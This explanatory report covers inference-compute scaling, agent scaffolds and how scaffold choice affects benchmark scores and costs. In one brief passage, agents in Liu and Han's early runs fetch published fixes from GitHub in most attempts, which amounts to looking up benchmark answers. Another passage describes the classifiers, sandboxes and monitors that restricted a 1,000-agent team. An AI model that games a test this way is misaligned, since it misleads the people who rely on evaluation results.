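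In language models, training and inference compute seem to trade off at a similar rate, though over a shorter range. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped released models by training compute and compared how many tokens the best in each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Those trained with about $10^{24}$ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about $10^{25}$ needed 111,300. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is almost exactly the Hex figure.

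The match is partly a coincidence, since this comparison counts tokens and Jones's counts compute. If the models with ten times the training compute had about three times as many parameters, each of their tokens would take about three times as much compute. The smaller models would then need only about five times the inference compute, less than in Hex. The groups also mix models from different companies and dates, so better training methods may explain some of the difference.

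Reasoning models provide another check on the Hex rate, though a weak one. At that rate, the 30-fold increase in cost per question that Ord found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be worth about as much as an 18-fold increase in pretraining compute. That is well within Ho and Berg's wide range for reasoning as a whole, but a much worse rate would also fit, and a 30-fold increase covers only about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

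There is good reason to doubt that the rate holds for all four. Snell and colleagues saw very little benefit from extra inference compute on the hardest questions for their model, where more pretraining worked better. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models from every half-year studied, although newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. Aschenbrenner was right that models would learn to work productively for far longer, but his figure for how much pretraining this would equal remains a guess.

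### Where the curves flatten

The broadest evidence from 2026 comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The researchers gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger compute budgets than benchmarks usually allow. When the text grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers per run.

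The table shows the average gain between the usual budget and the largest one tested. Some budget ranges are much wider than others, so the last column converts each gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
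| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench, tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small only because its budget grew by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than the newer ones, but that result is based on only 12 problems, and the average gain has a margin of ±11 points.

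These figures are closer to pass@k than to what a user would get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to resubmit added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Users rarely have the correct answers needed to give such feedback. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

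They also tried splitting the same number of tokens across several shorter attempts. This worked best on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. It worked worst on tasks where the model interacts with files or a running system, probably because each new attempt has to repeat the earlier work.

Gains have been especially persistent in cybersecurity. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated attacks by up to 59%, with no plateau. AISI also reported in March 2026 that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. Steady gains therefore require exponentially more tokens. If a doubling adds 3 points, another 30 points takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as many tokens.

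McFadyen and colleagues did later see plateaus on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest of the five models tested, at a high one. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the task is too hard for the model or that the model has little left to gain.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, whereas 20 hours of thought would be only 120,000 tokens by Aschenbrenner's conversion. Much of this 250-fold difference is probably because AISI also counts the tokens the model reads, including earlier text it has to process again at each step. A budget of a million tokens therefore allows far less than a million tokens of new reasoning.

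Newer models benefit more from large token budgets. With 2.5 million tokens, the latest models had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours, and raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased that task length to roughly 14 hours. The ability to use more inference compute seems to come from better training, so inference compute and training aren't simply substitutes.

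Making a model work longer doesn't always help. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in four domains and told them to continue whenever they tried to stop. Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and when this happened depended on the model and the domain. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent. The HealthBench result fits this, though it could also reflect how that benchmark scores answers.

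### Paying for every answer

A developer pays for better training once, however many people use the model, but longer reasoning costs money with every answer. Suppose two improvements raise a score equally, but one costs an extra $100 million in training and the other an extra 10 cents per question. Beyond a billion questions, the training is cheaper.

Snell and colleagues worked out the same trade-off in compute. Pretraining takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and using the model takes about 2. A model $M$ times larger therefore costs $M$ times as much both to pretrain on the same data and to run. For the same total, the smaller model could use

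$$M+3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1)$$

times its ordinary inference compute, where the two $D$s are the numbers of tokens in pretraining and in all later use. With $M=14$ and 0.16 tokens of use for every pretraining token, that is about 258 times. With 22 tokens of use for every pretraining token, it is only about 16 times. In their tests, extra inference compute generally beat the larger model on easy questions or when use was light. The larger model was usually the better investment for hard questions or heavy use, and a popular product can easily reach heavy use.

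The main reply to this objection is that prices are falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. At 13-fold a year, an answer that costs 30 times too much becomes affordable in about 16 months.

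The exact rate at which costs fall is uncertain. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 3.2-fold a year for problems from AIME 2024 and 24.5-fold for MATH-500. Ruiloba Portilla got a median of 73-fold for a broader index. One reader of the Epoch AI article pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, in which case prices may have fallen faster than costs.

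Falling prices resolve only part of the objection. They make it cheaper to match an earlier best score, but a user who wants the current best still pays for long reasoning. Prices also fall partly because developers train smaller models to do what once took a larger one, which replaces a recurring cost with a one-time training cost. Cheaper chips lower the cost of training too, so they don't by themselves make inference the better investment. Another reader argued that the price of completed work includes retries, checking and a person's approval, and expects it to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. That seems likely wherever a person still has to pick the right answer from several candidates.

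## How do tools and scaffolds turn a model into an agent?

A language model only outputs text. A scaffold turns it into an agent by carrying out the actions the model writes, such as running a command, and adding the results to the model's input. This repeats until the task is finished. Tools give the model abilities it lacks, while other parts of a scaffold help it keep using its existing abilities during long tasks. Developers increasingly train models to plan and to manage their own input, so newer models need less help from a scaffold. Models can also write scaffolds, but they can't yet reliably improve them.

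### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a website shows ten search results per page, and a user reports that the last result is missing from a search that finds 21. A coding agent might fix the bug like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, a list of tools (here, running a command and editing a file) and the format for requesting them.
2. The model requests a command that searches the project for "per_page". The request is ordinary text in the agreed format. The scaffold recognises it, runs the command and adds the output to the model's input.
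3. The output contains the line `pages = total // per_page`. In Python, `//` divides and drops the remainder, so 21 results get 2 pages instead of 3.
4. The model requests an edit that adds one page: `total // per_page + 1`. The scaffold changes the file.
5. The model requests a run of the project's tests. The test with 21 results passes, but a test with 20 results fails, because the code now gives 3 pages instead of 2.
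6. The model requests a different edit, `(total + per_page - 1) // per_page`, which rounds up correctly, and runs the tests again. They all pass.
7. The model writes a short summary without requesting a tool, and the scaffold stops.

If the tests had kept failing, the scaffold would eventually have reached a limit on steps, tokens, time or money and stopped. A model that had to answer directly could not have run the tests, and might well have submitted the incorrect edit from step 4.

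The model keeps nothing in its parameters from one step to the next. Everything it knows about the task so far is in its input, which grows by

$$h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the input at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the model writes and $o_t$ is the output that the scaffold adds. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the input reaches 200,000 tokens after 200 steps. By then the model has read about 20 million tokens in total, because each step starts from the whole history. Developers can avoid repeating much of that calculation by storing intermediate results, but the history may still outgrow the amount of text the model can take in.

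### What each part supplies

| Part | What it supplies | Whose ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Results the model can't reliably produce itself, such as what a program does when it runs | Lent |
| File access | Information that is in neither the prompt nor the model's parameters | Lent, though the model has to know what to look for |
| Memory | Notes that remain available after the original text has left the model's input | Lent storage for notes the model writes |
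| Context management | A shorter input, with old text summarised or removed | Mostly the model's own |
| Planning | A list of smaller steps and a record of which ones are finished | The model's own |
| Review by a second copy | A check by the same model without the first copy's train of thought | The model's own |

Running the tests in step 5 is a clear example of a lent ability. Without a computer to run the code, the model can only predict the test results. It may predict well, but its prediction can repeat a mistake it made in the edit.

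Planning and review add no outside information, so they can help only if the model already has some of the necessary ability. A second copy of the model, used as a reviewer, has the same parameters as the first, but it may notice a mistake because it starts afresh and checking a step is often easier than thinking of it. If the first copy gets 20% of its steps wrong and the reviewer catches three-quarters of those mistakes, only 5% of the steps are still wrong. The benefit is smaller if both copies share a misconception, which is quite likely since they are the same model.

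### From Toolformer to SWE-bench

ReAct (2022) showed a model how to use tools through examples in its prompt. The examples alternated written reasoning with actions, such as searching Wikipedia, and the results of those actions. Toolformer (2023) instead trained a model to use tools. It had the model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following text easier to predict. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the model when to call a tool and what input to give it.

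Other methods from this period had the model translate a problem into code and left the calculation to a Python interpreter. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude from this work, in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, that developers can make a model more reliable by moving fragile steps into tools, code or anything else that a program can check.

Early results on SWE-bench, the test of real programming issues, show how much a full loop could add. In the first experiments, the model received the issue and some files that a search program picked, and had to write the whole change at once. GPT-4 solved about 2% of the issues this way. In spring 2024, the first agent scaffolds, SWE-agent and Devin, solved about 12 to 14%.

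SWE-agent also used tools adapted to the model. Its file viewer displayed about 100 lines at a time, and its editor rejected changes that contained syntax errors. Qian and colleagues cite SWE-agent as evidence that the interface between a model and a computer can substantially affect performance.

These figures aren't perfectly comparable, because SWE-agent used a newer version of GPT-4 and Devin's developer tested it on only a quarter of the issues, but a sixfold increase is far too large to dismiss. GPT-4 could evidently write many of the fixes once it could find the right file and see what its changes did. Even with a scaffold, though, it failed on more than 85% of the issues, so the lack of a scaffold didn't explain most of its failures on this test.

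### What has moved into the model

Developers can train a model inside the loop, using the same kind of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Each attempt is then a series of requests and outputs instead of a single answer, and the reward can depend on whether the tests pass at the end. If attempts succeed more often when the model runs the tests before finishing, the model learns to run them without an instruction in the prompt.

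A model can learn to plan and take notes in the same way. It can also learn to manage its context, which scaffolds originally did with fixed rules such as deleting the oldest text. For example, OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, to condense its history and continue from the shorter version.

One sign of this shift is that scaffolds now need fewer instructions. Software developer Simon Willison reports that the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recently shrank by 80%. Adding examples to such a prompt is no longer best practice for models like Claude Fable 5, and lists of prohibitions can make the results worse. This evidence is indirect, since a scaffold with a short prompt can still do a lot of work in code.

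Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are more direct evidence. This benchmark consists of small games on a coloured grid, with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what completes a level. Players get credit for completing levels, but less if they take more actions than people do. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) report in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 out of 100 on the public games in a simple scaffold, while more elaborate scaffolds, developed with human guidance, raised its score to 100. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 on the official leaderboard with a simple scaffold.

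Astra apparently needed little of the extra structure that had helped Sol, though the leaderboard may not use the same games. But Astra still relied on its scaffold to preserve its reasoning between moves. Training also can't replace tools, because even if a model learns when to run a test, something outside the model still has to run it.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

Many agents can work on one task at the same time, each in its own loop, if the task divides into parts. The best current example is the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy

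$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

for any $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. A computer can check such a proof if someone rewrites it in a language like Lean, but this takes far more text, because Lean needs every step that a human reader would fill in.

Anthropic published the first complete Lean version, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days, in September 2026. Earlier attempts had some success, but the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Agents used the graph to choose what to prove next, and each proof had its own file, so they could work in parallel without editing the same text.

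Prove2Me gave the agents a shared memory and much of their planning structure, but the agents did the mathematics themselves. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's argument about the coefficients of certain functions. The second agent worked through an example, agreed and dropped its planned approach.

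Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, confirmed on his blog (Xena's *FLT*, 2026) that the proof is complete. The proof follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument rather than the modern proof that Buzzard had been formalising.

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in long projects of this kind: statements drift, dependencies tangle, and a repair in one place damages work elsewhere. Its scaffold also relies on a shared record, a single Lean file containing both the outline and the proofs. Separate agents build the file, audit it, prove its statements and repair it.

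In November, Anthropic tried the theorem again without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of that model. Each agent had a command line, a file editor, Lean and its own branch of a shared code repository. The agents used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. One agent was the lead and was told to divide the problem among the other 999.

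| | First proof | November experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Code repository and database |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional | None |

The November team was about nine times faster. It wrote a third as many tokens and wrote them about three times as fast, so both improvements contributed about equally. The number of agents grew by much more than a factor of three, which means the average agent wrote far less per hour. Many agents were probably waiting for Lean to check a proof or for other agents to finish something they needed.

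Work that has to happen in order limits what a larger team can achieve. If a share $s$ of a project must happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among $N$ agents, the project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}.$$

With 1,000 agents, the work gets done about 91 times faster if 1% of it is sequential, but only about 10 times faster if 10% is. These figures leave out the time agents spend coordinating.

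The experiment shows that a current model can organise a very large team with general-purpose tools, but not how much of the improvement came from the model. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, and with 47 lemmas that the first project had already proved, so they had part of the plan that the first team had to work out. The equipment also mattered. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

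Mathematics in Lean is also unusually well suited to teams of agents. The work divides into separate statements, and Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so one agent's faulty proof can't undermine the rest unnoticed. A team writing a business plan or designing an experiment would have no equally reliable way to check each part of the work.

A scaffold can restrict agents as well as help them. In the November experiment, each agent worked in its own isolated environment without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

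### Can a strong model write a scaffold for a weak one?

Qian and colleagues tested whether a strong model can raise a weaker one's score without training it. The strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini on four benchmarks with about 3,900 questions in total. The questions test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Each strong model could test its scaffold on 5% of the questions and revise it without limit.

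The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91%, and every strong model produced some improvement. The gains came mainly from moving work into ordinary code, using different procedures for different types of question, and enforcing the answer format. Making the small model reason for longer or sampling more answers helped less.

Code can keep track of people's beliefs for a language model. Suppose Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben then moves them to a bag. To work out where Anna will look, a program can keep a separate record of where each person thinks the keys are, and update it only for people who are in the room. The model only has to turn the story into a list of events. The hardest remaining questions involved several layers of belief, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks, or required guessing a person's goal from their actions.

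Most of this gain therefore came from the code, which did much of the belief tracking. GPT-5.4-mini itself didn't get better at it. The starting score also makes the gain look somewhat more impressive than it is. Two of the benchmarks offer only two possible answers, so 49% isn't far above guessing, and some of the original errors probably concerned the answer format. On one benchmark, the strong models found rules that produced the answers almost mechanically, and a scaffold built on such rules would be of little use on other kinds of questions.

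### Can a model improve its own scaffold?

Lehmann and Vahdati set a harder test, in which models had to build scaffolds for themselves and use them on unfamiliar games. They tested seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, with three independent runs for each of these nine set-ups. Each run had the same stages:

1. The model wrote a scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 from a minimal starting point, using a standard coding agent.
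2. It played five games through this scaffold.
3. It received the records and scores of those games and could revise any part of the scaffold, or leave it alone.
4. It played the same five games again and could make a second revision.

The researchers then tested all three versions from each run on 20 other games that they had not used for the revisions. They ran 2,025 evaluations in total, including those on the original five games.

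After two revisions, the average score had risen by 8.4 points on the original five games but by only 2.8 on the 20 new games. The 95% interval for the new games ran from −1.4 to 7.4, so the true average effect on them could be zero. Of the 27 runs, 15 improved on the new games and 12 got worse. The average starting score on these games was about 25, which left plenty of room for improvement.

Some single revisions to a scaffold were followed by large changes in score. One scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 29 to 54 after a revision to how it managed memory, observations and its budget of actions. Another Sol scaffold switched to independent calls with limited memory, and its cost fell from $31 to $7 per game, but its score also fell, from 44 to 22. Chance explains some of the smaller changes, since scores varied by about 4 points when the researchers ran one unchanged scaffold ten times.

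With 27 runs, the study could reliably detect only an average change of about 6.5 points or more, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. It gives stronger evidence that models fit a scaffold too closely to the games they have practised on, because the 5.6-point difference between the two gains has an interval from 1.8 to 9.8. Judging the revisions by the practice games alone would have greatly overestimated their benefit.

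Writing a good scaffold and improving it also turned out to be separate skills. GPT-6 Astra scored between 92.6 and 97.6 with scaffolds it built for itself, so a model can design an effective one without human help. But Claude Opus 5 averaged about 40 on the new games with its own final scaffolds, though it reached 100 on every public game with one developed under human guidance. The human-guided project also chose its design using all the public games, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of human guidance.

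Lehmann and Vahdati also gave scaffolds written by Sol to two other models, Terra and Luna, but their scores did not improve. A difference in tasks may explain why GPT-5.4-mini gained so much from stronger models' scaffolds while Terra and Luna did not. In GPT-5.4-mini's task, a strong model can write down in advance how to track who has seen what. In ARC-AGI-3, the scaffold's writer doesn't know the rules of a new game, so the model playing it still has to discover them.

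Part of the problem with the revisions was that no model kept its existing scaffold, even though the instructions allowed it. If the researchers had used whichever version did best on the five practice games, the average gain on the new games would have been 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.7, and 5 runs would have got worse instead of 12. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. They also cite a project that achieved gains on new tasks over 20 to 40 rounds of revision, with limits on the size of each edit and explicit rules for accepting it.

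## How much does the choice of scaffold change a model's score?

Swapping one competent scaffold for another usually changes a model's score by a few percentage points, which is often no more than the difference between two runs of the same scaffold. But some models score 10 to 30 points lower in one scaffold than in another, and a faulty integration between a scaffold and a benchmark can lower a score by 50 points. Measuring the scaffold's effect requires testing different scaffolds with the same model, because leaderboards often list systems that differ in both.

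### Where the scaffold mattered a lot

Scores varied widely between scaffolds when developers were still learning to build them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 34% and 63% across nine scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench issues. Three submissions of one company's scaffold with this model scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8%. Pimpale and colleagues (2025), cited in Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), reported a similar range, from 33% with low elicitation effort to 62.2% with high effort.

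An even larger gap came mostly from a formatting problem. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, tested the model GLM 5.1 in a scaffold called OpenClaw on 350 real software issues. With a minimal connection to the benchmark, the model had to write its change as a patch, a text that lists the lines to remove and add in a strict format. It solved 19.3% of the issues. With a full connection, the model edited the files directly and a program produced the patch, and the score rose to 71.2%. (An earlier version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%.)

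In the minimal set-up, the benchmark couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches because they were badly formed, compared with less than 1.5% in the full set-up. Of the patches that did apply, about 62% solved the issue in the minimal set-up and 72% in the full one. GLM 5.1 evidently had the ability to fix many of the issues in both set-ups, and most of the 52-point gap comes from its difficulty writing patches by hand.

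Zheng and colleagues also compared seven complete scaffolds, running each three times with each of three models. The best and worst scaffolds scored about 10 points apart with GLM 5.1 and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 24 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest model. GenericAgent came last every time. Without it and a version derived from it, the gaps shrink to 4.4, 5.6 and 10.3 points. GenericAgent was also the cheapest with every model, so it may have sacrificed accuracy to reduce cost.

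Starace's own experiment tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model ran in three scaffolds: the ReAct loop of reasoning and actions, one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that had the model write a full plan before carrying it out. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater, and 56% with ReAct. This 28-point gap was the largest in the experiment. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was 6 points.

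It is hard to know how much of the 28-point gap comes from how the scaffolds organised the work. ReAct had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools and almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct for Opus, so the tools may well explain much of the gap. Software errors also ended about a fifth of Opus's attempts in those two scaffolds. Excluding these attempts gives a gap of 28 points, while counting them as failures gives 14. Excluding them overstates the gap if the errors fell mainly on hard questions. Starace also switched off reasoning for every model, and a scaffold that makes a model plan probably helps less if the model already reasons at length before it acts.

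### Where it hardly mattered

In February 2026, METR found no clear benefit from two of the best-known commercial scaffolds. It measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared them with the same models' results in its own general-purpose scaffolds. To account for chance, METR repeated the comparison on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat a simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5%.

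Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR notes that people mostly use products like Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas its tests have no human in the loop. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, even though no user was present.

Two smaller studies followed. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, July 2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and found gaps between scaffolds of 2 points for one model and 8 for the other. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, September 2026) compared each vendor's own scaffold with a neutral one on 80 programming tasks that were private or too new for the models to have trained on. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in its vendor's scaffold than in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher.

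The Opus average combines two much larger differences in opposite directions. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from real code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. Even the overall average is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −10.0 to +7.5 points.

The best evidence that the choice of scaffold has small effects comes from *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026). Unlike most comparisons, the study also reran unchanged set-ups as a check. It used Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. Seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of them also attempted 447 others.

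| What changed between two runs | Hard tasks whose result changed (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, reports that researchers at Berkeley also found only a small effect. They ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, a minimal scaffold with four basic tools, and changing the scaffold moved the models' pass rates by only a few points.

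But Liu and Han found real differences for particular models. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, although the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

### Noise and failures

Some of the disagreement between these studies is probably noise. Suppose two runs disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ tasks, and each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of

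$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

If two runs of the same set-up disagree on 13% of 45 tasks, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so a gap of several points is ordinary. If they disagree on 7% of 445 tasks, the standard deviation is only 1.3 points. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 26.7 points, but the test had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks and not statistically significant.

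Reporting the gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds exaggerates the effect further. If someone ran five equally good scaffolds once each on 63 tasks, and any two runs had different results on 13% of the tasks, the best and worst scores would typically be about 7 points apart by chance.

Chance can't explain the largest gaps, though. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) paired five models with four scaffolds, and also tested Claude and GPT in their vendors' own scaffolds. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the scaffold OpenHands but only 30% in Pi. GPT-6 Astra did better in Pi, solving 60% compared with 49% in OpenHands. Each pairing ran only once, but Claude's 27-point gap amounts to 17 tasks. Claude would rank above GPT on a leaderboard that used only OpenHands, but far below it if the leaderboard used only Pi.

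Li and colleagues also read the records of matched runs and found that the scaffold often mattered most when something went wrong. In one task, which was to move some text in an image, the model Kimi K3 made the same mistake in both Pi and a scaffold called openJiuwen. It started an image editor with a command that left out the instruction to quit, so the editor kept running. Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, and the run was stuck until its 40 minutes ran out. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported the timeout to the model. Kimi then identified the missing instruction, checked the image and finished the task, all within 11 minutes.

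GPT-6 Astra rarely needs this protection, because it sets its own time limits on most commands in Pi. OpenHands has a different weakness, which is that it ends a run if the model repeats the same failing action. This happened 55 times, 48 of them in runs with Kimi.

The 9-point deficit that Liu and Han found for OpenCode probably has a similar cause. Qwen3.8-27B often hit the length limit for a single response. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and all but one failed.

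A flaw in a scaffold lowers a model's score only if the model tends to trigger it. Two well-built scaffolds usually perform about equally with a capable model, because the model triggers few flaws in either. Models differ in which flaws they trigger, so results from one model carry over badly to another.

### Task type and training

The scaffold's effect also depends on the kind of task. In a code repository, a capable model can do nearly everything through a command line, so extra tools may add little. Other work probably depends more on what the scaffold supplies. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests everyday digital work, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of the 77 tasks when run in Codex and 13.0% when run in Qwen Code, another coding scaffold.

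Scaffolds also matter more when the model's context is limited. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one scaffold. The first kept the whole conversation, while the second shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. Under a tight context limit, the first solved 43 of 169 tasks and the second solved 72, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). A model with a million-token context would rarely need this help on tasks of the same size.

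Internet access can make a scaffold look better than it is. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and those using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut off the network. Without this precaution, a scaffold with a good web tool could win just because it makes the answers easier to look up.

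Training ties some models to a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when run in another. Vendors often build their own scaffolds, so one might expect each model to do best in its vendor's scaffold.

Models only sometimes score best in their own vendor's scaffold. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code gave Claude its best score on two of three benchmarks, but Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its best. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a DeepSeek model scored 4.4 points higher in DeepSeek's scaffold than in a generic one, while a GLM model scored 6.8 points lower in its vendor's scaffold.

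A model may score lower in a rival company's scaffold than in a neutral one. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, with 900 attempts for each pairing of model and scaffold. All five OpenAI models scored lowest in Claude Code, though one scored only 0.2 points lower there than in Codex. More training may remove such a disadvantage. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's score by 22.6 points in Codex but by only 0.6 in Qwen Code, probably because the model already worked well there.

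### What the scaffold costs

The choice of scaffold often has a bigger effect on cost than on the score. In Liu and Han's tests on the hardest tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. The model passed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

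Most of the cost comes from text that the model has to read again at every step. If a scaffold sends $P$ tokens of instructions and tool descriptions each time, and each of $T$ steps adds $g$ tokens to the history, the total input is

$$TP+g\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens, and mini-SWE-agent's about 800. The model processes them again at every step, along with the tokens added by all earlier steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, 100 steps use a total of 6.6 million tokens in Claude Code and 5.0 million in mini-SWE-agent. But the number of steps can matter more than the length of the instructions, because the total reprocessed from earlier steps grows with the square of the number of steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. At 1,000 tokens a step, that comes to 7.1 million and 10.0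 million tokens, so mini-SWE-agent uses more despite its shorter instructions. Liu and Han's measurements showed the same reversal.

A more expensive scaffold can also score lower. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of tasks at $4.66 each in Pi, and 52% at $19.94 each in DeepSeek's scaffold. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that seven models cost 5 to 30 times more to run in Claude Code than in Pi.

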